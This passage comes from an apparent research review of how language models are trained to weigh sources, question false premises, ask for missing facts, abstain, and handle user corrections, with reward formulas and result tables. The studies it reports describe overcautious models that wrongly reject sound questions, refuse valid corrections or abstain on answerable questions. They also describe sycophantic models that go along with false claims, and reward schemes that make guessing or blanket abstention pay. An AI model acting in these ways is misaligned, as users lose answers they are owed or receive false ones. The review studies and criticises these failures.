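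The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions to show which were true. Afterwards, its answers reflected the first source's new statements more than the second's. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it was larger in bigger models. The model had come to learn more from the source with the better record, although nobody had trained it to compare sources.

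However, this falls short of sound judgement about sources. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements from a source it had never seen before than on statements from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In a version where one source was right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. The effect also appeared only when the model learned the statements in training. When the researchers put the statements in the prompt instead, they saw ordinary use of the prompt and no sign of the effect.

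### Searching past repeated claims

For models that choose their own search queries, scrutiny includes deciding whether to keep looking. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) studied what happens when many pages repeat the same false claim. They took questions that require linking several Wikipedia articles, kept the passage with the true answer, and added up to eight reworded copies of a false answer. With eight copies, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously got right.

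The copies worked mainly by keeping models from finding the true source. Each search returned only three passages, so the copies filled the results and the model stopped searching. When models found the true source, they followed the false claim 25% to 34% of the time with eight copies, no more often than with one. When they didn't find it, they followed the claim 70% to 85% of the time. Teaching a model to weigh the documents it retrieves would therefore solve only part of the problem.

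Ordinary reinforcement learning made things worse. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, a guess can only help. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore changed the reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, having found the original source | 1 |
| Right answer, without having found it | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is available | 0 |
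| Any other answer | −λ |

Suppose the model has found the source and has a probability p of being right. Answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The researchers set λ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 9%. A value of 1 would put it at 50%.

Standard GRPO would undermine this scheme. Suppose that two of six outputs abstain on an answerable question and get a reward of 0, while the other four are wrong and get −λ. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation. Both are proportional to λ here, so the abstentions get an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong answers −0.71 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Models trained with the standard formula soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. EchoSpec drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

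Before this reinforcement learning, the model trains on examples of successful searches. A 32-billion-parameter model produced these examples using hints about which articles to look for, and the researchers then removed the hints. The training data includes repeated true claims in the same wording as the false ones, so the model can't succeed by distrusting anything it sees several times.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Follows false claim (eight copies) | Finds original source (eight copies) | Abstains when evidence is missing |
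|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8 | 7.1 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 15.9 | 1.4 |
| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 37.6 |

The trained model followed false claims half as often, and it did about as well with two search engines it hadn't trained with. But it was not very selective about when to abstain. It declined to answer 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available, a d′ of only about 0.3. Some of the refusals when evidence was available may have been reasonable, since the model often failed to find it, but users would still be left without answers to answerable questions.

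A different approach trains a separate critic without changing the answering model. *ALIGNRAG* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used critique fine-tuning to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to compare an answer with the retrieved documents and suggest corrections. On two sets of factual questions that weren't in the training data, its advice worked 12.1% better than self-critique and 2.2% better than advice from an untrained 72-billion-parameter critic. As with the critics described earlier, this shows that the advice is useful but doesn't show that the critic itself reasons better.

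### What the tests covered

Few of these studies tested ordinary reasoning, and most tested only modest changes in the kind of source.

| Training | New material in the tests | Reasoning tests beyond factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting word problems | Longer problems | The same kind of word problem |
| SCOPE | Irrelevant sentences, altered problems, other user opinions | MIST questions without context; altered school mathematics |
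| Reward for evidence | New examples of the same kinds of distractor | Mathematics, science and logic with distractors |
| Credibility labels | Outdated and fabricated news | None |
| Source reputation | New statements from the same sources | None |
| EchoSpec | Two new search engines | None |
| ALIGNRAG | Two new sets of questions | None |

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, argue that this kind of training generalises poorly because real documents differ from the training data. They therefore propose a method that needs no training and scores individual facts for credibility. Their concern is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Credibility labels worked for reasons not seen in training, and EchoSpec worked with new search engines, but SCOPE's resistance to false hints barely reduced sycophancy.

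## Training models to challenge questions and users, and the cost in wrongful rejection

Researchers have trained models to object when a question is unsound or the person asking it is mistaken. A model trained this way can make three kinds of error on sound input.

| Error | Sound item | Flawed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a true premise | A question about software that Bill Gates developed | The same question about Thomas Edison |
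| Rejecting a valid correction | The model is wrong and the user suggests the right answer | The model is right and the user suggests a wrong answer |
| Abstaining on an answerable question | A complete problem | The same problem without a fact it needs |

The closer the sound and flawed versions are in wording, the better the test, because the model then can't succeed by recognising the style of a trick question.

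Wrongful abstention is the hardest of these to define, since a question can have an answer that a particular model doesn't know. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) deals with this by testing the model before training it to abstain. The trained model should still answer the questions it originally got right and abstain on those it got wrong.

### Questions with false premises

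GPT-3 once answered that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it answered that they don't. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, found the same pattern in several other models, and suspected that the models had the knowledge to reject false premises but no practice at doing so. For their dataset, FalseQA, twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then edited each one as little as possible to make its premise true.

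The researchers trained models to label each question as tricky or sound, then explain the false premise if it was tricky or answer it if it was sound. The table shows the results for MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. The last two columns come from a separate set of ordinary science questions. The quality score is based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

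| Training | False premises recognised | Ordinary questions called tricky | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, with replay | 72.1 | 1.8 | 30.4 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8 | 12.6 | 32.3 |
| 1,187 pairs, with replay | 85.6 | 1.4 | 49.1 |

A few hundred pairs can hardly have taught the model much about tigers or Edison, so the training probably brought out knowledge it already had. But it also made the model call many ordinary questions tricky and answer the rest badly. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary science questions into the training, a method called replay. This removed most of the false alarms, but answer quality recovered only partly, and less so with the smaller training set.

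These are old models, and Hu and colleagues found that ChatGPT already handled such questions well. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, *FaultyScience*, built from more than 15,000 faulty questions that students supplied. One question describes a classifier with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall on balanced data, and asks for its F1 score. On balanced data, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%, so the three figures cannot all be correct. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score anyway, but found the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

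This difference was typical. Qwen2.5-72B objected to only 10.8% of the faulty questions when asked to answer them, but identified a problem in 95.0% when asked to look for one. Ahn and colleagues conclude that models know the questions are faulty but fail to act on it. The 95.0% is weaker evidence of that knowledge than it appears, because the test contains no sound questions, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

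Their remedy, DeIllusionLLM, trains a model to choose between answering a question and diagnosing it. For each training question, they collect an ordinary answer and a diagnosis, from either the model itself or GPT-4. They put a marker at the start of each to show which it is, and train the model on both. The marker is one token among perhaps hundreds, so the training loss counts it separately from the N tokens that follow:

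$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{mode}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{diagnosis}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{answer}}$$

Training Qwen2.5-72B on its own outputs raised its rate of objection to faulty questions from 10.8% to 67.8%, while training it on GPT-4's outputs raised the rate only to 42.7%.

However, the training data contains no set of sound questions, and every question appears with both markers. If p is the probability of the diagnosis marker, the marker's share of the loss is −log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 1/1.6, or 62.5%, for every question. The objective therefore does not train the model to diagnose faulty questions more often than sound ones. Some of the training questions may be sound, since for about 92% of them, only one of two annotators considered the question faulty.

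The model distinguished somewhat between faulty questions and others, presumably because of its earlier training. The version trained on GPT-4's outputs chose the diagnosis marker for 54.1% of the faulty questions, 32.1% of 187 causal-judgement questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and 19.9% of GPQA questions. It often answered the question even after choosing the marker, but it gave a diagnosis instead of an answer for 12.8% of the causal-judgement questions and none of the GPQA questions.

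The self-trained version objected more often to faulty questions, but Ahn and colleagues give no such breakdown for it. Its accuracy fell by two questions out of 187 on causal judgement and by 0.2 points on GPQA. These small drops are mildly reassuring, although its GPQA score of about 34% was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. There is no sign that learning to diagnose questions made it better at answering them.

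The benchmark can also be too strict. In one item, the model was asked how many bits a hexadecimal digit needs and given 1, 2 and 8 as options. It answered 4, which is correct, but Ahn and colleagues count this as an error because it didn't point out that the options were wrong.

### Questions with missing information

When a problem lacks a necessary fact, the most useful response is often to ask for it. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained small Qwen models to do this with a method called GRIL. They took a set of mathematics problems, deleted a sentence containing a number from each, and mixed in an equal number of complete problems. If the model correctly reports that information is missing, the training program supplies the deleted sentence and the model continues.

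For an incomplete problem, the reward combines early detection with a correct solution. If both base rewards are 1, it is

$$R = 0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

where n is the number of turns before the model asks. A model that asks immediately and then solves the problem earns 1, and one that wastes a turn first earns 0.85. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 and an unnecessary request costs 2.

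Qiu and colleagues report precision and recall on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems. These figures are enough to calculate the false-alarm rate and d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier.

| Model | Incomplete problems detected | Complete problems wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 41.9% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after | 86.1% | 3.5% | 2.9 |
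| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 75.6% | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 88.6% | 1.7% | 3.3 |

Both models became much better at telling the two kinds of problem apart, rather than just objecting more often. For the larger model, a warning in the prompt achieved much of the same effect, raising detection of incomplete school problems from 28.0% to 81.5%, compared with 88.0% for GRIL and 90.3% for supervised training on similar data. The GRIL model was better at using the missing fact once it was supplied, solving 73.5% of the problems, compared with 62.7% with supervised training and 54.9% with the warning.

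The training also carried over to commonsense questions and to ones that require linking several facts, again with a premise removed. The smaller model's success rate on the commonsense questions rose by more than 18 points. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often false alarms occurred on either type of question, so the models may have become too quick to ask.

Scores on complete problems rose too. The smaller model went from 52.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics and from 26.4% to 34.0% on MATH-500. The larger model went from 77.1% to 83.7% and from 43.7% to 46.2% on the same two tests. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a problem is solvable makes a model reason more carefully. But half the training consisted of ordinary problems with a reward for correct answers, and no control model was trained only on those. The baselines also look too low. Even after training, both models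 scored about 20 points below the MATH results that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives for the same models without this training. The training may largely have helped them handle this experiment's prompts and answer format.

### Corrections and challenges from users

If every user in the training data is wrong, a model trained against sycophancy can learn to disagree with users in general. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested for this with 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly. They added a message in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer, and measured how often the models accepted it.

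Models with supervised training against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these valid corrections. The researchers' own method, SMART, did much better, at 64.8% to 79.6%. It first explores many possible lines of reasoning for each prompt, somewhat as a chess program explores moves, with more branches where the model is less certain how to continue. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

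$$\text{reward for step } t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

Here H_t is the entropy after step t, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible answers. If a step takes the model from an even split between two answers (1 bit) to 90% confidence in one of them (0.47 bits), its reward before normalisation is 0.53. Entropy falls just as far if the model becomes confident in the wrong answer, so training also needs a separate reward for a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the collected reasoning with both rewards.

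The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-7B. In the middle column, the user's question contains a false claim.

| Method | Correct despite a false claim | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Supervised training against sycophancy | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 50.3 | 79.6 |

The prompted model accepted most valid corrections but also accepted false claims. Supervised training made it somewhat more resistant to false claims, but it also rejected many more valid corrections. SMART did best on both measures, which suggests that it learned to judge what users said. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the valid corrections all came with an admission that the user was unsure. It also lacks an acceptance rate for the untrained model without the step-by-step prompt, so the exact effect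 of training is unknown.

SMART made models more resistant to false claims but didn't improve their reasoning on other tasks. Qwen's scores fell by 1.9 points on programming, 2.9 on a broad knowledge test and 2.3 on school mathematics. Llama 2's scores also fell on all three, by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

#### Training for both resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, included examples of both in the training data. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so each debate formed a tree of replies. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. A reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later.

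The researchers trained the model on preferences between pairs of alternative replies, as SCOPE did. Their persuasion-balanced training used equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. They trained a control model only on cases where it should keep its answer. Half of the test set consists of right answers challenged with a wrong claim, and the other half of wrong answers challenged with a right one.

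| Model and training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| Resistance only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
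| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resistance training made all three models reject most valid corrections. It didn't even improve the largest model's resistance on average, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Before being asked "Are you sure?", the resistance-trained model scored 43.9% and the untrained model scored 73.1%. After the question, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the resistance-trained model and 33.0 for the untrained one, so a simpler test that measured only this drop would have made the training look successful. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

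To find out what led the balanced 8-billion-parameter model to change its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its decisions. The statistical model predicted them with 96% accuracy from the probabilities the language model assigned to its original answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible, but it offers little protection when the language model assigns a high probability to a false answer.

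The skill carried over from trivia to commonsense reasoning, but it improved accuracy only when the models discussed their answers. When the 70-billion-parameter model discussed questions with the 8-billion one, balanced training raised their final accuracy from about 76% to 78%, averaged over both speaking orders. Before any discussion, the larger model's accuracy was between 73% and 75% with or without the training.

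### The hallucination tax

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to abstain, because every training problem has an answer and only right answers earn a reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect in four models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training on competition mathematics, and on 8% afterwards.

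They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by removing or blurring necessary information. A manual check of 300 samples found about 87% of such rewrites valid. The model earned 1 point for a right answer or a justified "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from ordinary training and the second from training with the unanswerable problems.

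| Model | Abstains on unanswerable mathematics | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Average accuracy on solvable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The unanswerable problems raised abstention above its original level in the three larger models. The smallest model needed a 30% share of unanswerable problems. Including these problems lowered scores on solvable ones by 2 to 4 points on average, and by 3 to 10 points on AMC23.

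Some loss is to be expected from the reward. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at u, and would solve it with probability p if it did have an answer. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain on every problem that it would solve less than 11% of the time. If half are unanswerable, it should abstain on everything. In practice, models can partly tell them apart, but when half of all problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the solvable ones still fell from about 55% to 45%. For those, Song, Shi and Zhao report only accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from abstention.

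The high abstention rates on factual questions are weaker evidence of transfer from mathematics than they appear, because all the factual test questions were unanswerable, such as one about where all aliens are. A model that abstained on nearly every factual question would do just as well.

#### Counting abstentions on both sides

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, report abstentions on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples from many subjects, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for a right answer and −1 for "I don't know".

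| Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Without unanswerable examples | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

The full method was a great improvement on the untrained model, which abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues' claim that it preserved performance on answerable questions is true only in comparison with that model. Training without the unanswerable examples gave 10 points higher accuracy. Most of that difference seems to come from abstention, because the full method correctly answered 71.9% of the answerable questions it attempted.

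Transfer to new material was much weaker. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark not in the training data, the model went from abstaining on 30.0% of unanswerable questions to 40.1%, and from 15.3% of answerable ones to 16.8%. d′ rose only from 0.5 to 0.7, even though the supervised stage had covered many subjects.

#### When the model can't find the answer

A model that searches for information may be asked answerable questions whose answers it can't find, and abstaining is then reasonable. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such questions and found that simple remedies had erratic effects. With 30% unanswerable questions in the training data, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning abstained on 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that first learned from examples of successful searches abstained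 on only 2%.

A fixed reward for abstention could be even worse. In the model without the initial supervised training, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a right answer, led to abstention on 99.9% of questions. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that EchoSpec dropped. When one response abstains and the rest are wrong, the abstention gets the same advantage from a reward of 0.05 as from a reward of 1.

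Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on difficulty. If the model had previously answered a question correctly with probability p, abstaining on it earned

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

apart from an adjustment that discouraged too much or too little abstention overall. With γ at 0.2, abstaining pays better than trying only when p is below about 25%. In the model with initial supervised training, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions and right answers from 55 to 53, or about seven wrong answers avoided for each right one lost.

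Other recent work also suggests that how much abstention training hurts performance depends on the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) reports that several earlier methods increased abstention but considerably lowered accuracy, while its own method reduced false answers to factual questions and raised accuracy by 3 to 4%.

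### Comparing the remedies

Replay, penalties for unjustified objections and balanced data all reduce wrongful rejection, but they work differently.

Replay mostly protects the kinds of question it includes. In the FalseQA experiment with all 1,187 pairs, replaying science questions almost eliminated false alarms on other science questions. On FalseQA's own sound questions, which resemble the trick questions, the published scores imply a false-alarm rate of 14.6% without replay and 12.2% with it. The model's d′ on the pairs was about 2.3 without replay and 2.2 with it. The model had apparently learned from replay to recognise ordinary science questions, but had not become better at judging premises.

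A penalty for wrongful abstention can also leave discrimination unchanged. Liang and colleagues varied theirs:

| Penalty | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 1.3 |

The full penalty raised accuracy by 11 points by making the model more willing to answer, but the model also answered more unanswerable questions. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for most uses, though the model got no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

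Balanced data, which mixes sound and flawed cases, has the best record of teaching models to tell the two apart. Balanced persuasion training more than doubled the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B kept its correct answers, without making it less open to correction. GRIL, which combines balanced data with a penalty, also improved this ability. Leaving out the sound cases can seriously weaken it, as when SCOPE trained a Llama model only on misleading hints and the model began to go against correct ones.

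However, balancing sound and false questions of one kind isn't enough. FalseQA's training data had a sound question for every false one, but without replay the model classified up to a quarter of ordinary science questions as tricky. A sensible training set would combine closely matched pairs, which teach the model to tell sound questions from false ones, with ordinary tasks from many subjects, which show it where objections are seldom needed.

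Even a well-trained model may object too often if flawed questions are rare. After training with GRIL, the smaller Qwen model wrongly flagged only 3.5% of complete problems in a test where half the problems were incomplete. If one problem in a hundred were incomplete and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 80% of its requests for missing information would be unnecessary.

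## How released models handle doubtful input

Many released models now reason at length before answering and often check their own work, which might make them better at noticing a false premise or a missing fact. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training, because two models usually differ in size, data and several training stages. Some studies come closer to isolating it by switching one model's reasoning on and off, or by testing a model before and after a single training stage. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

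### False claims stated as fact

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models with reasoning off or low, and again with more reasoning. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five queries that assumed the claim more and more strongly. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, the neutral query asks the model to verify the claim, and the strongest demands a comprehensive report confirming it. A response counts as accurate if it agrees with a true claim or disagrees with a false one.

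Each cell of the table gives the percentage of accurate responses, first with little or no reasoning and then with more.

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2 → 75.1 | 45.1 → 58.1 | 15.5 → 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 69.8 | 54.7 → 67.2 | 36.5 → 55.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 → 77.3 | 59.7 → 66.3 | 46.5 → 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3 → 74.1 | 63.3 → 68.3 | 54.3 → 63.3 |
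| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 → 82.8 | 71.6 → 73.2 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 → 86.2 | 68.6 → 73.7 | 45.3 → 58.8 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11.5 points, but the models still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims at the strongest level.

Some models improved partly because they became more willing to disagree. Qwen3-8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally gained far more on true claims than on false ones. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 73.6% to 68.1% when users asked for an article supporting a false claim, which was the second-strongest wording.

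Stronger wording made the models more likely to agree with both true and false claims. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims fell from 84.0% for the neutral question to 58.8% for the demand, while its accuracy on true claims rose from 80.3% to 91.4%. Some of the drop on false claims may reflect compliance with a writing request rather than failure to detect the error. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS or Qwen3-32B supported a false claim, and found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. About 12% of the responses involved made-up evidence, nearly always after a request for an article or report.

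### Problems with missing information

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked models unanswerable questions. The simplest was "What is the value of a?", with no further information. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

For a fairer test, the researchers removed one number from each of 582 school math problems and compared the models' responses to the incomplete and complete versions. The first two models in the table are ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and the other three are reasoning models.

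| Model | Abstains on incomplete problems | Tokens, incomplete | Tokens, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| OpenAI o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

All five models abstained on at most 1.4% of the complete problems, so R1 and o3-mini avoided almost no false alarms by abstaining less often. But o1 did better than either ordinary model, which shows that long reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at abstaining when a problem is incomplete.

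The reasoning models often noticed the flaw. R1's reasoning questioned whether the problem was solvable in 95.5% of the incomplete cases, on average at about the second step. The published rates don't cover complete problems, so they can't show whether a model might voice the same doubts there out of habit. However, R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response to incomplete problems and only about 4 times per response to complete ones, so it was clearly reacting to the missing number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain from answering when it isn't. Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a faulty question and objecting to it.

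#### Before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how often it abstained when it should.

The most useful comparisons are between two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models are a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Reasoning training lowered correct abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Fan and colleagues also tested the Qwen pair and found that abstention on incomplete school problems fell from 44.0% to 16.0%. When the reasoning models were given more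 tokens, their answers became more accurate, but they generally abstained even less.

Two pairs are too few to show that all reasoning training has this effect, but there is some evidence about which stage causes it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and found that its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced correct abstention. This agrees with the hallucination tax that Song, Shi and Zhao measured in their own training runs.

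Supervised training can pass on the habit with very few examples. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model's answers became much longer, and it abstained less often on school problems with missing information. R1 itself had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so most of the examples presumably taught the smaller model to keep going when it should have abstained.

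### Questions with no right option

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler test, in which researchers remove the right answer. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what 0 + 0 is, offered only 1 and 4, labelled A and B, and told them to respond with only the letter. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the right answer. The table shows pass rates on the arithmetic questions. The last column covers models the researchers call aligned, meaning that their developers trained them further on human preferences.

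| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0 | | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 | | 39.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 |

In three of the four families, the aligned model did much worse than the base model. Góral and colleagues conclude that alignment can weaken critical judgement, but a base model that ignores the instruction and writes "0" also passes the test, so a high score may reflect a failure to follow instructions more than good judgement. A small change to the prompt also greatly changed some aligned models' scores. When the prompt mentioned that the answer might not be among the options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.1% to 99.0%, though GPT-4o reached only 0.9%.

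Letting four models reason step by step raised their scores on this test by more than 85%. Comparing a simple sum with two options is easy, so working out the answer exposes the fault almost automatically.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026), a newer medical study, explicitly allowed models to abstain if no option was appropriate, so they could object without disobeying the instruction. Half of the exam questions had no correct option. The study also tested open-ended health questions and queries that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately with an ordinary prompt and with one that encouraged caution.

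| Model | Exam questions with no right option (MedQA) | Open-ended questions | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

On a second exam, the models chose an invalid option 53% to 82% of the time with the ordinary prompt. They are far more capable than most models in the 2025 study, so better general reasoning hasn't eliminated the problem.

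The rankings also change with the type of question. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to pick an invalid exam option but the least likely to go along with an adversarial query, so a model's score on one such test is a poor guide to how readily it will object elsewhere. Models were also much more cautious when the danger was obvious. When open-ended questions lacked necessary details, models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of the cases that seemed low-risk, but in only 5% to 36% of the urgent ones.

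### Rejecting valid claims

Most of these tests check only for too little doubt, but Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, also checks for too much. Chang's benchmark contains 454 short scenarios, each with a claim about cause and effect. In one, patients who take a drug die more often than others, but doctors give it only to the sickest, so the claim that the drug causes the deaths is unjustified. In another, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary.

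Chang calls this pattern the Skepticism Trap. The first two columns of figures below come from the simplest scenarios. The other columns come from 304 harder scenarios, in which the model judged whether a piece of causal reasoning was valid. Whatever it answered, it then received a message saying that the answer might be wrong and asking it to think again.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Accuracy before and after the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
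|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100 | 100 | 98.0 → 61.5 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 100 | 87.8 → 84.5 | 12.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 100 | 61.8 → 87.2 | 20.7 | 100.0 |
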